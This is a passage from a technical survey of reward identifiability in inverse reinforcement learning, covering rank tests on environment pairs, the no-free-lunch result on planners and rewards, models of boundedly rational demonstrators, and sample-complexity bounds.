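The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so an experimenter can run the test before collecting any demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues tried it on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the highest possible rank, 35, for every pair. The rank was also high enough to pass the test on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent's moves went in unintended directions with different probabilities in the two environments.

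The reward may be easier to identify in these generated environments than in real ones. Many real environments contain exogenous variables, such as the weather or a stock price, which the agent's actions do not affect. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward then cannot be identified, however many demonstrators are observed. For example, a farmer may love or hate sunshine, but nothing the farmer does changes the weather, so that preference never affects a choice.

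Rolland and colleagues' model of a firm deciding how much to invest has 400 states, each of which includes an exogenous productivity level. Two versions of the environment gave a matrix rank of 552, well short of the 799 required for identifiability. Rewards fitted to two environments can still be good enough for computing the optimal policy in a third. Rolland and colleagues show that this holds exactly when adding the third environment to the matrix raises the rank by |S|, which means that it adds no information about the reward. In the firm model, the condition held for a third environment with much more volatile productivity.

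The theorem requires that the two demonstrators have the same reward and that the observer know both discount factors and the temperature. Two people who differ in patience may well also differ in what they want. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one demonstrator adapt as the environment changes over time, which they consider especially relevant to finance. It is more plausible that the reward stays the same in this case, although one person's preferences can change.

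### Nearly identical environments

The rank test is binary, and passing it can be misleading. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the two-state matrix still has rank 3, so the reward is formally identifiable. But very different rewards produce almost the same behavior in both demonstrators.

The problem is visible in the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. One is always zero because of the constant. The smallest of the others measures how much the policies respond to the hardest-to-detect change in the value functions.

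| | Discounts 0.9 and 0.5 | Discounts 0.9 and 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 2.45 | 2.68 |
| Smallest nonzero singular value | 0.326 | 0.0075 |
| Second demonstrator's chance of choosing B if v(B) = 0 | 80% | 80% |
| The same if v(B) = 10 | 6.8% | 78.4% |
| The same if v(B) = −10 | 99.5% | 81.6% |

The equations use differences between the two policies' log-probabilities. Errors in these differences can grow by a factor of up to about 3 (1 ÷ 0.326) when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and up to about 134 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

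Suppose the true reward is the one with v(B) = 0, and the observer knows the first policy exactly but estimates the second demonstrator's probability as 78.4% in both states instead of 80%. Then the only reward that fits, up to a constant, is the one with v(B) = 10, which reverses the ranking of the immediate rewards in both states. An error of that size is quite likely with 600 recorded choices in each state, because the standard error of each estimate is then about 1.6 percentage points. Estimating v(B) as accurately as one could with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 takes about 1,600 times as many demonstrations, because the gap between the discount factors here is 40 times smaller and sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices.

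Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest, which is about 7.5 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and 360 for 0.9 and 0.89. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the same weakness as an angle. The undetectable changes to the reward form a subspace in each environment, and "principal angles" measure how far two such subspaces point in different directions. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second controls how badly a recovered reward can perform in a new environment. Applying this to the two-state example gives a second angle of 15.4 degrees for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and 0.3 degrees for 0.9 and 0.89.

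*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a small largest angle guarantees transfer of learned rewards between the two similar environments, while a large second angle allows transfer to arbitrary ones. Similar environments therefore reveal little about what a demonstrator wants, but a learned reward can safely be reused between them.

Errors in estimated transition probabilities can make the rank test pass when it should fail. Suppose "switch" fails 10% of the time for both demonstrators, who both have a discount factor of 0.9. The observer estimates the failure rate separately from each demonstrator's records and gets 9% and 11%. The environments are identical, so the correct rank is 2, but the estimated matrices differ slightly, so the calculated rank is 3.

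Rolland and colleagues guard against this by requiring the smallest nonzero singular value to exceed

ε × √(2|A|) × (the larger discount factor)

where ε bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix. In this example the singular value is 0.0015 and the threshold is 0.036, so the test rightly withholds a yes. They also show that the number of sampled transitions needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε².

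### Letting the observer choose the environments

An observer who designs the environments can avoid near-duplicates. Amin and Singh study this setting for exactly optimal demonstrators whose rewards depend only on the state. Each choice the demonstrator makes gives only an inequality on the reward, so two environments are rarely enough to identify it, but well-chosen environments narrow the set of possible rewards very quickly.

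Their first algorithm assumes that the observer can set any transition probabilities. It starts by pairing the states. In each pair, the demonstrator can stay or move to the other state, and the choice reveals which has the higher reward. The preferred states go on to another round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best is left. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

The algorithm then places every other state on a scale between the worst and best states. In state s, one action keeps the demonstrator there forever. The other leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α. The demonstrator's choice shows whether R(s) is above or below the average reward of that gamble. The observer adjusts α and repeats, halving the range of possible values for R(s) each time. One environment can test all the states at once, each with its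 own α.

The algorithm needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments to estimate the rewards of d states to within ε on Amin and Singh's scale from 0 to 1. About 30 environments are enough to estimate the rewards of 1,000 states to within 0.001. The guarantee does not cover demonstrators who are indifferent to everything.

Few experimenters can change the environment so freely. When the observer has to choose from a fixed list, Amin and Singh use a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteeing the largest reduction in the volume of rewards consistent with the data, whatever the demonstrator does there. They prove that this rule guarantees nearly the same reduction as the best possible strategy with only a logarithmic factor more experiments. They note that the greedy choice can't be calculated exactly without further assumptions, so they approximate it by sampling environments and rewards.

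They tested the approach on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The observer could only add or remove walls. Even the best method using a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5, half the range of the rewards. Changing the walls helps because it changes how far away each reward is. A demonstrator who always heads for the larger reward may turn to a smaller one once the larger is a long detour away, and the distance at which this happens shows how the two compare.

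### Tasks with a fixed end

A single environment can be enough if the task ends after a known number of steps. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies softmax demonstrators in this setting. The reward function is the same at every step and no reward follows the last one, so the last choice depends only on immediate rewards. In the two-state example, the three rewards would be easy to tell apart from a last choice in A.

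Kim and colleagues define two levels of identifiability. A reward is weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the total reward of every possible trajectory, up to a constant shared by all trajectories from the same starting state. It is strongly identifiable if behaviour determines the reward of every state-action pair, up to a single constant.

If transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, weak identifiability always holds. At a temperature of 1, the probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the log ratio of two trajectories' probabilities equals the difference between their total rewards. The remaining problem is to recover the separate rewards from the totals.

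For this, Kim and colleagues use a path matrix. It has one row for each possible path and one column for each state-action pair, and each entry counts how often the path uses the pair. When there is no discounting, the reward is strongly identifiable if and only if the rank of the matrix equals the number of state-action pairs. Here is the path matrix for the two-state environment, with two choices starting from A:

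| Choices | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, then stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, then switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch, then stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch, then switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rank is 4, so unlimited records of just two choices would identify the reward up to a constant, whereas an endless record of the same demonstrator in a task that never ends would not.

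The number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the task, so the path matrix soon becomes too large to write out. Kim and colleagues avoid writing it out by using a "domain graph", which has a point for each state-action pair and an arrow from one pair to another if the second can directly follow the first. The graph is coverable if, for some t, the demonstrator can get from a starting point to every point in exactly t steps. If weak identifiability holds, coverability guarantees strong identifiability in tasks of at least 2t steps. If every point can also be reached from every other, coverability is necessary as well. In that case, the graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the lengths of all its loops.

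A knight on a chessboard shows why a reward can't be identified in a periodic graph. Every move takes the knight to a square of the opposite colour, so every loop has an even length. Adding 1 to the reward of each move from a white square and subtracting 1 for each move from a black square changes the undiscounted total by the same amount for all paths of the same length from a given start, so the change can't be detected from the knight's behaviour. If the knight could also stay where it is, some loops would have an odd length and the reward would become identifiable. Kim and colleagues similarly advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences from its path through a maze to let the mouse stay in place.

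Their test for connected graphs computes the greatest common divisor of the loop lengths, and its running time is proportional to the number of arrows. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves has 400 points and 1,600 arrows. For graphs that aren't fully connected, they check coverability by raising a transition matrix to a high power, which takes time on the order of n³ log n for n points. Passing this second test still proves identifiability, but failing it is inconclusive.

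Random transitions can prevent even weak identifiability. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, so the whole state is exogenous, like the weather in the farmer example. One reward is the same everywhere, while another is 10 higher in one special state. The agent can't affect the chance of visiting that state, so it chooses its actions uniformly at random under both rewards. Yet the second reward gives higher totals to trajectories that pass through the special state.

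This example also shows that, contrary to a common belief, the probability of a softmax agent's trajectory is not always proportional to the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its reward. Under that formula, the agent would visit the special state more often, but it has no way to do so.

Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to many environments with random transitions. They require similar conditions on loops, and also that each state have at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. The counterexample is far from meeting this second condition, because all its actions have the same effect. *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) also uses linear algebra to characterise several kinds of identifiability in tasks with a fixed end.

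### Assumptions that select a reward

If the observer has only one environment and no fixed end, it needs an extra assumption to determine the reward. One option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, "stay" and "switch" then have the same immediate reward, so the demonstrator's preference for B must come entirely from the value of being there. The only reward function that fits, up to an added constant, is 1.54 higher in B than in A.

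Behaviour can contradict this assumption. If the demonstrator chose B 80% of the time in A but only 70% of the time in B, the choices in the two states would imply different values for the same gap, and no state-only reward would fit. Even when the assumption holds, it is not always enough to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the demonstrator can reach either of them in one step from some common state. With deterministic transitions, a state-only reward is identifiable exactly when a chain of links joins all the states. The knight example fails this condition too, because no square leads in one move to both a white square and a black one.

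A second option is Magnac and Thesmar's normalisation, which assumes that the reward of a reference action, or anchor, is known in every state. The formula for the anchor's reward then gives one equation per state for the unknown value function, and these equations have exactly one solution if the discount factor is below 1.

The choice of anchor can reverse which state appears more valuable. If the observer assumes that staying has a reward of zero in both states, moving from A to B has a reward of 13.86, moving back has a reward of −13.86, and A is the more valuable state. If the observer instead assumes that switching has a reward of zero, staying has a reward of 0.73 in B and −0.73 in A, and B is the more valuable state. Both reward functions fit the behaviour perfectly. An anchor adds information only if its reward is known, for example because the action means leaving the market and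 earning nothing.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features also reduces the number of unknowns. With three features for the firm (sales, remaining capital and investment), Rolland and colleagues found that two environments identify the reward exactly, with no unknown constant. The features must also satisfy a rank condition. *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, part of the documentation for the econirl software library, describes recovering the weights by comparing each action's features with the anchor's. A feature with the same value for every action in a state cancels out of these comparisons, so they cannot determine its weight.

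The problem is harder when the reward changes over time, because there is a free parameter for every state at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, consider two assumptions for this case. The first is that the reward changes as few times as possible. Finding the sparsest solution to a problem is generally computationally hard, but they prove that their algorithm finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. It works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval for as long as a constant reward can explain the behaviour in it, and then starting a new one. Several rewards may achieve the smallest number of changes.

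The second assumption is that the rewards at all times are combinations of a few unknown features. Recovering such rewards requires finding a low-rank matrix, which is again hard in general. Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a convex problem that often has a low-rank solution.

Their experiment with the first method separates the limits of computation from the limits of data unusually clearly. The environment was a grid of 25 squares, and the reward changed five times over 50 steps. The algorithm found every change when given the exact policy, but needed 8 million trajectories to do the same from recorded data. With 1 million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. The algorithm was fast throughout, but with too few trajectories its estimate of the policy was not accurate enough. When the data are noisy, a reward with fewer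 changes also fits, and the method's assumption leads it to choose that reward.

### When the test is affordable

Checking identifiability takes little computation when the problem is small enough to write out as a table. Standard methods find the rank of Rolland and colleagues' matrix in on the order of |A| × |S|³ operations. For the firm, with 400 states and 20 actions, that is about a billion operations, which takes a laptop seconds. If the rank is too low when calculated from exact transition probabilities, the obstacle is missing information, and these environments cannot identify the reward without further assumptions.

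If the rank is high enough but a program still returns the wrong reward, the cause is less clear. The algorithm may be at fault, or the environments may be so similar that small errors in the policy cause large errors in the recovered reward. The singular values help distinguish these two cases.

The tests become impractical on larger problems. For the machine with 20 switches, the standard rank calculation would take around 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Kim and colleagues' loop test would still be easy, because the graph would have only about 4 million arrows, but each extra switch doubles that number, and at 50 switches it would exceed 4 × 10¹⁵. Both tests need the full table or graph as input, so an observer who has only the machine's rules may be unable to find out whether the reward is identifiable.

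## Arguments and experiments on demonstrators who plan imperfectly

The results so far assume that the observer knows the behavioural model, such as exact optimality or a softmax with a known temperature. People do not follow any such rule closely. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but a softmax model cannot represent this planning error. An observer who took the behaviour at face value would infer that the student likes to lose sleep over deadlines and then miss them.

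### Unlimited data and computing without a behavioural model

In the 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano gives an observer unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, and still very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy universe.

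Accuracy is the usual standard for a good model, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, a machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and the lookup table of that behaviour doesn't contain this information. Christiano also doubts that there is always a fact about what a person is optimising. A principled answer for the human brain might be "reproductive success", which is not the kind of goal the question is meant to identify.

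Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. The difficulty arises in tasks like designing a city or running a company. The observer already has all the behavioural data and computing power it could use, so for these tasks it must lack some other kind of information.

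### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved theorems about this difficulty. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's policy π exactly. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

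Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem states that for every policy π and every reward, some planner maps that reward to π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Without a behavioural model, the policy therefore rules out no reward, whereas a softmax model with a known temperature leaves only one free number per state.

A machine that acts on its guess about the reward can do very badly. A policy's regret is the best achievable total reward minus what the policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is a reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

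The total rewards of the best and worst policies differ most under some reward R. A policy that earns x under R earns −x under −R. Its regrets are therefore (best − x) under R and (x − worst) under −R, where best and worst are the highest and lowest totals under R. These regrets add up to (best − worst), so at least one of them is half that difference or more. In the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, totals range from −10 to 10, so every policy has a regret of at least 10 under some reward that the behaviour has not excluded.

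Watching the demonstrator in more environments does not remove this ambiguity, because an agent that minimises −R behaves exactly like one that maximises R, whatever the transition probabilities or discount factor.

### Why simplicity may not select the true pair

Scientists often choose among theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

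| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always returns π | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

With a few extra lines, the shortest program for any compatible pair can apply the planner to the reward and produce π. A few more lines turn π into any pair in the table. The shortest program for each absurd pair is therefore at most a small constant, c, longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.

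Similarly, adding a minus sign to the true reward and another to the true planner's input gives a planner-reward pair with the opposite reward, the same behaviour and nearly the same length.

Simplicity favours the absurd pairs only if the true pair is longer than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, because a realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy also does not determine which behaviour counts as biased, since American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour differently. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a true pair only 20 bits longer than an absurd one would start out about a million times less probable.

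### How much depends on the planners and the language

The no-free-lunch theorem holds only if the admissible planners include some that ignore the reward. If the observer allows only softmax planners with a known temperature and discount factor, the earlier theorem applies. If the observer also allows planners that favour worse actions, the sign of the reward becomes ambiguous too. The regret result holds only if both R and −R remain possible, so it fails if the observer can assume that the person does better than chance.

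The planner that considers only immediate rewards is harder to rule out. It closely resembles the agent with v(B) = 0 in the two-state example, whose choices fit a discount factor of zero. Some people are that impatient in some situations, so a rule that excluded all such planners would sometimes be wrong.

The simplicity argument also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language the true pair could be written as the single character "0". They therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions between pairs are short.

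Even in a reasonable language, pairs with similar description lengths can have very different probabilities. If c were 100 bits, the true pair could be 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as an absurd one under the prior without contradicting the theorem. The proofs show that a simplicity prior does not clearly rule out the absurd pairs, but the stronger claim that it makes them more probable than the true pair rests on the conjecture. The result about opposite rewards is more robust, because replacing "highest" with "lowest" takes very few bits in any ordinary language.

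No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the observer in this argument already has more power than an unlimited computer could provide. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that penalise long running times. This penalty does not exclude the planner that always returns π, which is as fast as the policy itself. The planner that compares immediate rewards is slower, because it has to run the policy once for each action. Their proof sketch avoids the extra running time by also assuming that admissible planners can read the reward's source code, which lets them skip the comparison.

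### Adding assumptions about the planner

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these "normative assumptions" from behaviour alone.

The process that produces the behaviour is another source of information. Suppose Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Alice may want to win money and think that Bob is bluffing, or may want to flatter Bob by losing and think that Bob has the one hand that wins. These two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. An observer who knew Alice's decision procedure could tell them apart by checking whether Alice estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would still have to know what the variables in that procedure stand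 for, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

Shah and colleagues tested two sets of assumptions about the planner in experiments. Both sets assume that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. One adds that the observer knows the true reward in some tasks, and the other adds that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes with rewards on seven squares. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the chance of slipping. Half of the twelve also made softmax errors. The observer used a neural network as an adjustable planner and had 8,000 demonstrated policies. Shah and colleagues then had an optimal agent pursue the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned.

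| What the observer assumed | Share of maximum reward, averaged over demonstrators |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator follows a softmax | 79.7% |
| The planner is unknown, but some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| The planner is unknown, but close to optimal | 86.4% |
| The planner is unknown, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating the no-free-lunch theorem in practice. The network without a starting assumption learned an almost worthless reward but predicted behaviour better. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimality. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have selected the network with the worse reward.

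The observer's score also suffered because its neural network only approximates planning. With an optimal demonstrator, the version with some known rewards scored 86.9%, and replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score to 98.1%. But the same exact planner scored only 8.7% when the demonstrator made softmax errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the time being, the benefit of learning people's biases was smaller than the loss from approximate planning. Their demonstrators were simulated, so the experiment does not show whether it is reasonable to assume that people are near-optimal.

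### When a wrong behavioural model is harmless

If every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, it matters which errors are harmless, and Skalse and Abate give exact conditions. Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the rule the demonstrator really follows. When the demonstrator's reward is R₂, the observer sees the policy g(R₂) and infers a reward R₁ such that f(R₁) = g(R₂). The error is harmless if R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever this equation holds.

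They consider two kinds of equivalence. The weaker requires that the rewards have the same optimal policies, and the stronger that they rank all policies in the same order. Apart from trivial cases, their results are as follows:

| Assumed model | Harmless errors if only optimal policies matter | Harmless errors if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Softmax of ordinary optimal Q | Any, provided every action has positive probability and the best actions are the likeliest | Wrong temperature |
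| Entropy-regularised softmax | No simple description | Wrong temperature |

A wrong temperature is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, not how they rank policies.

Even small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities have no such guarantee. Suppose the entropy-regularised demonstrator in the two-state example has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. The reward with v(B) = −150 fits the behaviour perfectly under the assumed value. Under the correct value, the same reward makes it best to go to A and stay there, although the demonstrator chose B 80% of the time.

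That example is a worst case. The observer could equally have picked the reward with v(B) = 0, which gives the right optimal policy under both discount factors. The misleading reward also contains values above 130, so a modest limit on the size of rewards would exclude it. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that the data do not prevent such a mistake, but it does not establish how often real algorithms make it.

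Experiments suggest that even a wrong temperature can matter. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022), which used simulations and feedback from real people, overestimating how rational people are badly damaged reward learning, and fitting the temperature to human data improved it. These results are consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the observer sees the whole policy and may scale the reward freely.

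An observer with little data and a fixed list of candidate rewards cannot correct a wrong temperature by rescaling the rewards. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 60% of the time, but the observer believes the figure is 95%. A mistaken choice should count as evidence of 1.5 to 1 for the wrong reward, but the observer treats it as 19 to 1.

### How a known limitation makes mistakes informative

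A demonstrator's limited computation influences which behaviour occurs, so it belongs in the behavioural model, while an observer's limited computation affects how much can be learned from that behaviour. An observer with a supercomputer who watches a beginner play chess still has to account for the beginner's short searches.

When the observer knows how a demonstrator's planning is limited, mistakes can reveal more about its reward than perfect planning would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole and two rewards. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference.

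Suppose, for illustration, that the rational agent moves away 80% of the time under either preference. Seeing it move away then does not change the odds between the two preferences. If the optimist heads for the preferred reward 80% of the time and for the other 20%, each move toward a reward multiplies the odds that the agent prefers it by 4, and three independent moves toward it multiply them by 64. This inference depends on knowing that the agent is an optimist. If the observer thought it equally likely that the agent was drawn to the smaller reward, the same moves would not change the odds.

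Limited search can have the same effect. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent that goes to a blue star when there is no other star, and to an orange star when both are easy to find. In a maze where the orange star is harder to find, but no further away, the agent goes to the blue one. No reward makes all three choices optimal. A softmax based on the true values cannot explain the switch from orange to blue either, because those values are the same in both mazes. A limit on how far the agent searches explains all three choices, and an assistant that inferred this limit could hint at the way to the orange star.

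### Experiments with search budgets

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an observer that models planning explicitly. The simulated agent searches until it has explored a randomly drawn number of states, carries out the partial plan it found, and then searches again. The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, maintains a set of hypotheses about the agent's goal and current plan. It gives more weight to hypotheses that match each new observation, and extends a hypothesized plan only when the agent reaches the end of that plan or does something unexpected.

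They compared the algorithm with a Bayesian form of IRL that assumes softmax errors and solves the forward problem for every possible goal. They also tested an "oracle" version, which was given the trajectories in advance and used them to select which states to compute. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the trajectory, followed by its average computing time per step.

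| Task | Possible goals | Plan search | Bayesian IRL | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

In the gem and intrusion tasks, ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than random guessing. The oracle version used the same behavioural model and identified the goal at least 80% of the time, so the trajectories contained information about the goal. The ordinary version failed because it could not solve the forward problem in the time allowed. It could solve that problem in the taxi task, which has only 125 states, and there it beat the plan search.

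Modelling a limited planner saved computing time here because the observer only had to simulate short searches. It also produced correct answers earlier in the gem task. After a quarter of the trajectory, the plan search identified the right gem 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the oracle version.

The two models also draw different inferences from backtracking. In one example, an agent heads towards a yellow gem and then turns back for a second key, which it needs to reach a blue gem. The plan search switches to favouring the blue gem, as people do, while the softmax model treats turning back as a random error and continues to favour the yellow one. Across ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, the plan search's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the oracle baseline.

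Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the same planner that their algorithm assumes to generate the inefficient trajectories for the accuracy tests, which gives the algorithm an advantage. On plans from five human volunteers, the algorithm still identified the goal 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the block task. But it always had a short list of possible goals, so these results do not show that it could recover an arbitrary reward.

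Jacob and colleagues infer the search budget as well as the reward. They use planners that improve their answer step by step, so a single run gives predictions for every budget up to the largest one considered. For example, a search to depth 20 passes through every smaller depth on the way.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method in mazes with five exits, using simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model and 16% for a model with a fixed depth of 20. It also recovered the agents' search depths almost perfectly. They attribute the remaining prediction errors to the inferred rewards, so even under ideal conditions the method inferred search depths more accurately than rewards.

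The gains were much smaller with people. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the budget model and the softmax model were about equally accurate, at 83% to 84%. With chess players grouped by strength, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves and the best alternative 43.77%. The inferred budgets were still meaningful, since they rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time available. But the chess model assumed that players want to win, so the result shows that an observer who knows the reward can learn about the planner, which is easier than learning both at once.

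### Bounds on how badly a demonstrator performs

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only that the observer knows roughly how good each demonstrator is, not what kind of mistakes to expect. Each demonstrator has a declared upper bound ε on how far its average reward per step falls short of the best possible. The observer keeps every reward function under which all demonstrators meet their bounds. To give ε a fixed scale, rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1 over all state-action pairs.

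For example, suppose a single state has two actions, x and y, with rewards a and 1 − a. If one demonstrator always takes x and loses at most 0.2 per step, a must be at least 0.4. If another always takes y and loses at most 0.3, a can be at most 0.65. Together, these bounds put a between 0.4 and 0.65, so either action could be better.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of possible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator has a small enough bound and spends enough time on state-action pairs that the earlier ones never tried. If the earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 10% of its discounted time outside them, a bound below 0.001 is enough. The average reward of a pair is also very small on this scale, so this requirement is less strict than it looks.

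They also prove that the observer can recover rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal or nearly so, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. This requires demonstrations varied enough that every seriously wrong reward would make some demonstrator look worse than declared. Two common alternatives are to fit a softmax with a separate temperature for each demonstrator and to learn from a ranking of the demonstrators. Either can select a reward under which the optimal policy looks substantially suboptimal, even with data from which the new method recovers nearly the right set of rewards.

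These constraints are linear, so standard optimisation methods handle them efficiently when the environment fits in a table. Justifying the bounds is harder, because a demonstrator's shortfall depends on the true reward and the observer cannot calculate it from behaviour. A bound that is too small can exclude the true reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, each bound is a normative assumption. It can rule out a reversed reward, under which a competent demonstrator would look far worse than the bound allows, but not a constant reward, so the observer still needs another rule for choosing among the rewards that remain.

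## Proofs about how much data reward inference needs

To prove that 50 trajectories are enough to estimate a reward, theorists must first define which reward the estimate should be close to. Because many rewards fit the same demonstrations, some theorists try to recover every reward that fits, some test proposed rewards one at a time, and some use a fixed rule to pick one representative. Each of these problems has a unique answer, so theorists can ask how much data is needed to find it.

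### The set of all rewards that fit

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to estimate the whole feasible reward set. They assume that the demonstrator is exactly optimal in an undiscounted task of H steps, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. The observer can use a simulator to sample a next state for any state, action and step.

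Scoring an estimate requires a distance between the estimated set of rewards and the true set. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and step. The Hausdorff distance between the sets is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other. Measuring in both directions matters because an estimate containing only the zero reward would lie entirely inside the true set, and only the distances measured from the true set would show how much the estimate left out.

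This target also satisfies Hadamard's stability condition. Metelli and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities cause only small changes in the feasible set. Errors in the demonstrator's estimated action probabilities don't matter as long as the observer knows which actions the demonstrator ever takes, because an exactly optimal agent randomizes only among equally good actions.

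Some common restrictions on the reward destroy this stability. For example, suppose rewards may depend only on the state, and the demonstrator chooses an action that leads to state X with probability 50.1% and to state Y otherwise, over an alternative that leads to each half the time. Every reward that fits must value X at least as highly as Y. If the observer estimates the probability as 49.9%, every reward that fits the estimate must instead value Y at least as highly as X. The true set includes a reward of 1 for X and −1 for Y, and the closest reward in the estimated set gives both states 0, so the distance between the sets is at least 1 however small the error. If rewards may also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the chosen action offsets the error, so a small error no longer causes a large change in the set. Requiring the demonstrator's actions to beat all others by a fixed margin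 can be even worse, because the estimated set may be empty.

### How the requirement grows

Metelli and colleagues prove that any algorithm that gets within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ needs, in the worst case,

Ω((H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S))

calls to the simulator. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Ω means that the requirement grows at least this fast, up to a constant factor. The theorem gives the observer the demonstrator's exact policy for free, so the bound counts interactions with the environment and no demonstrations.

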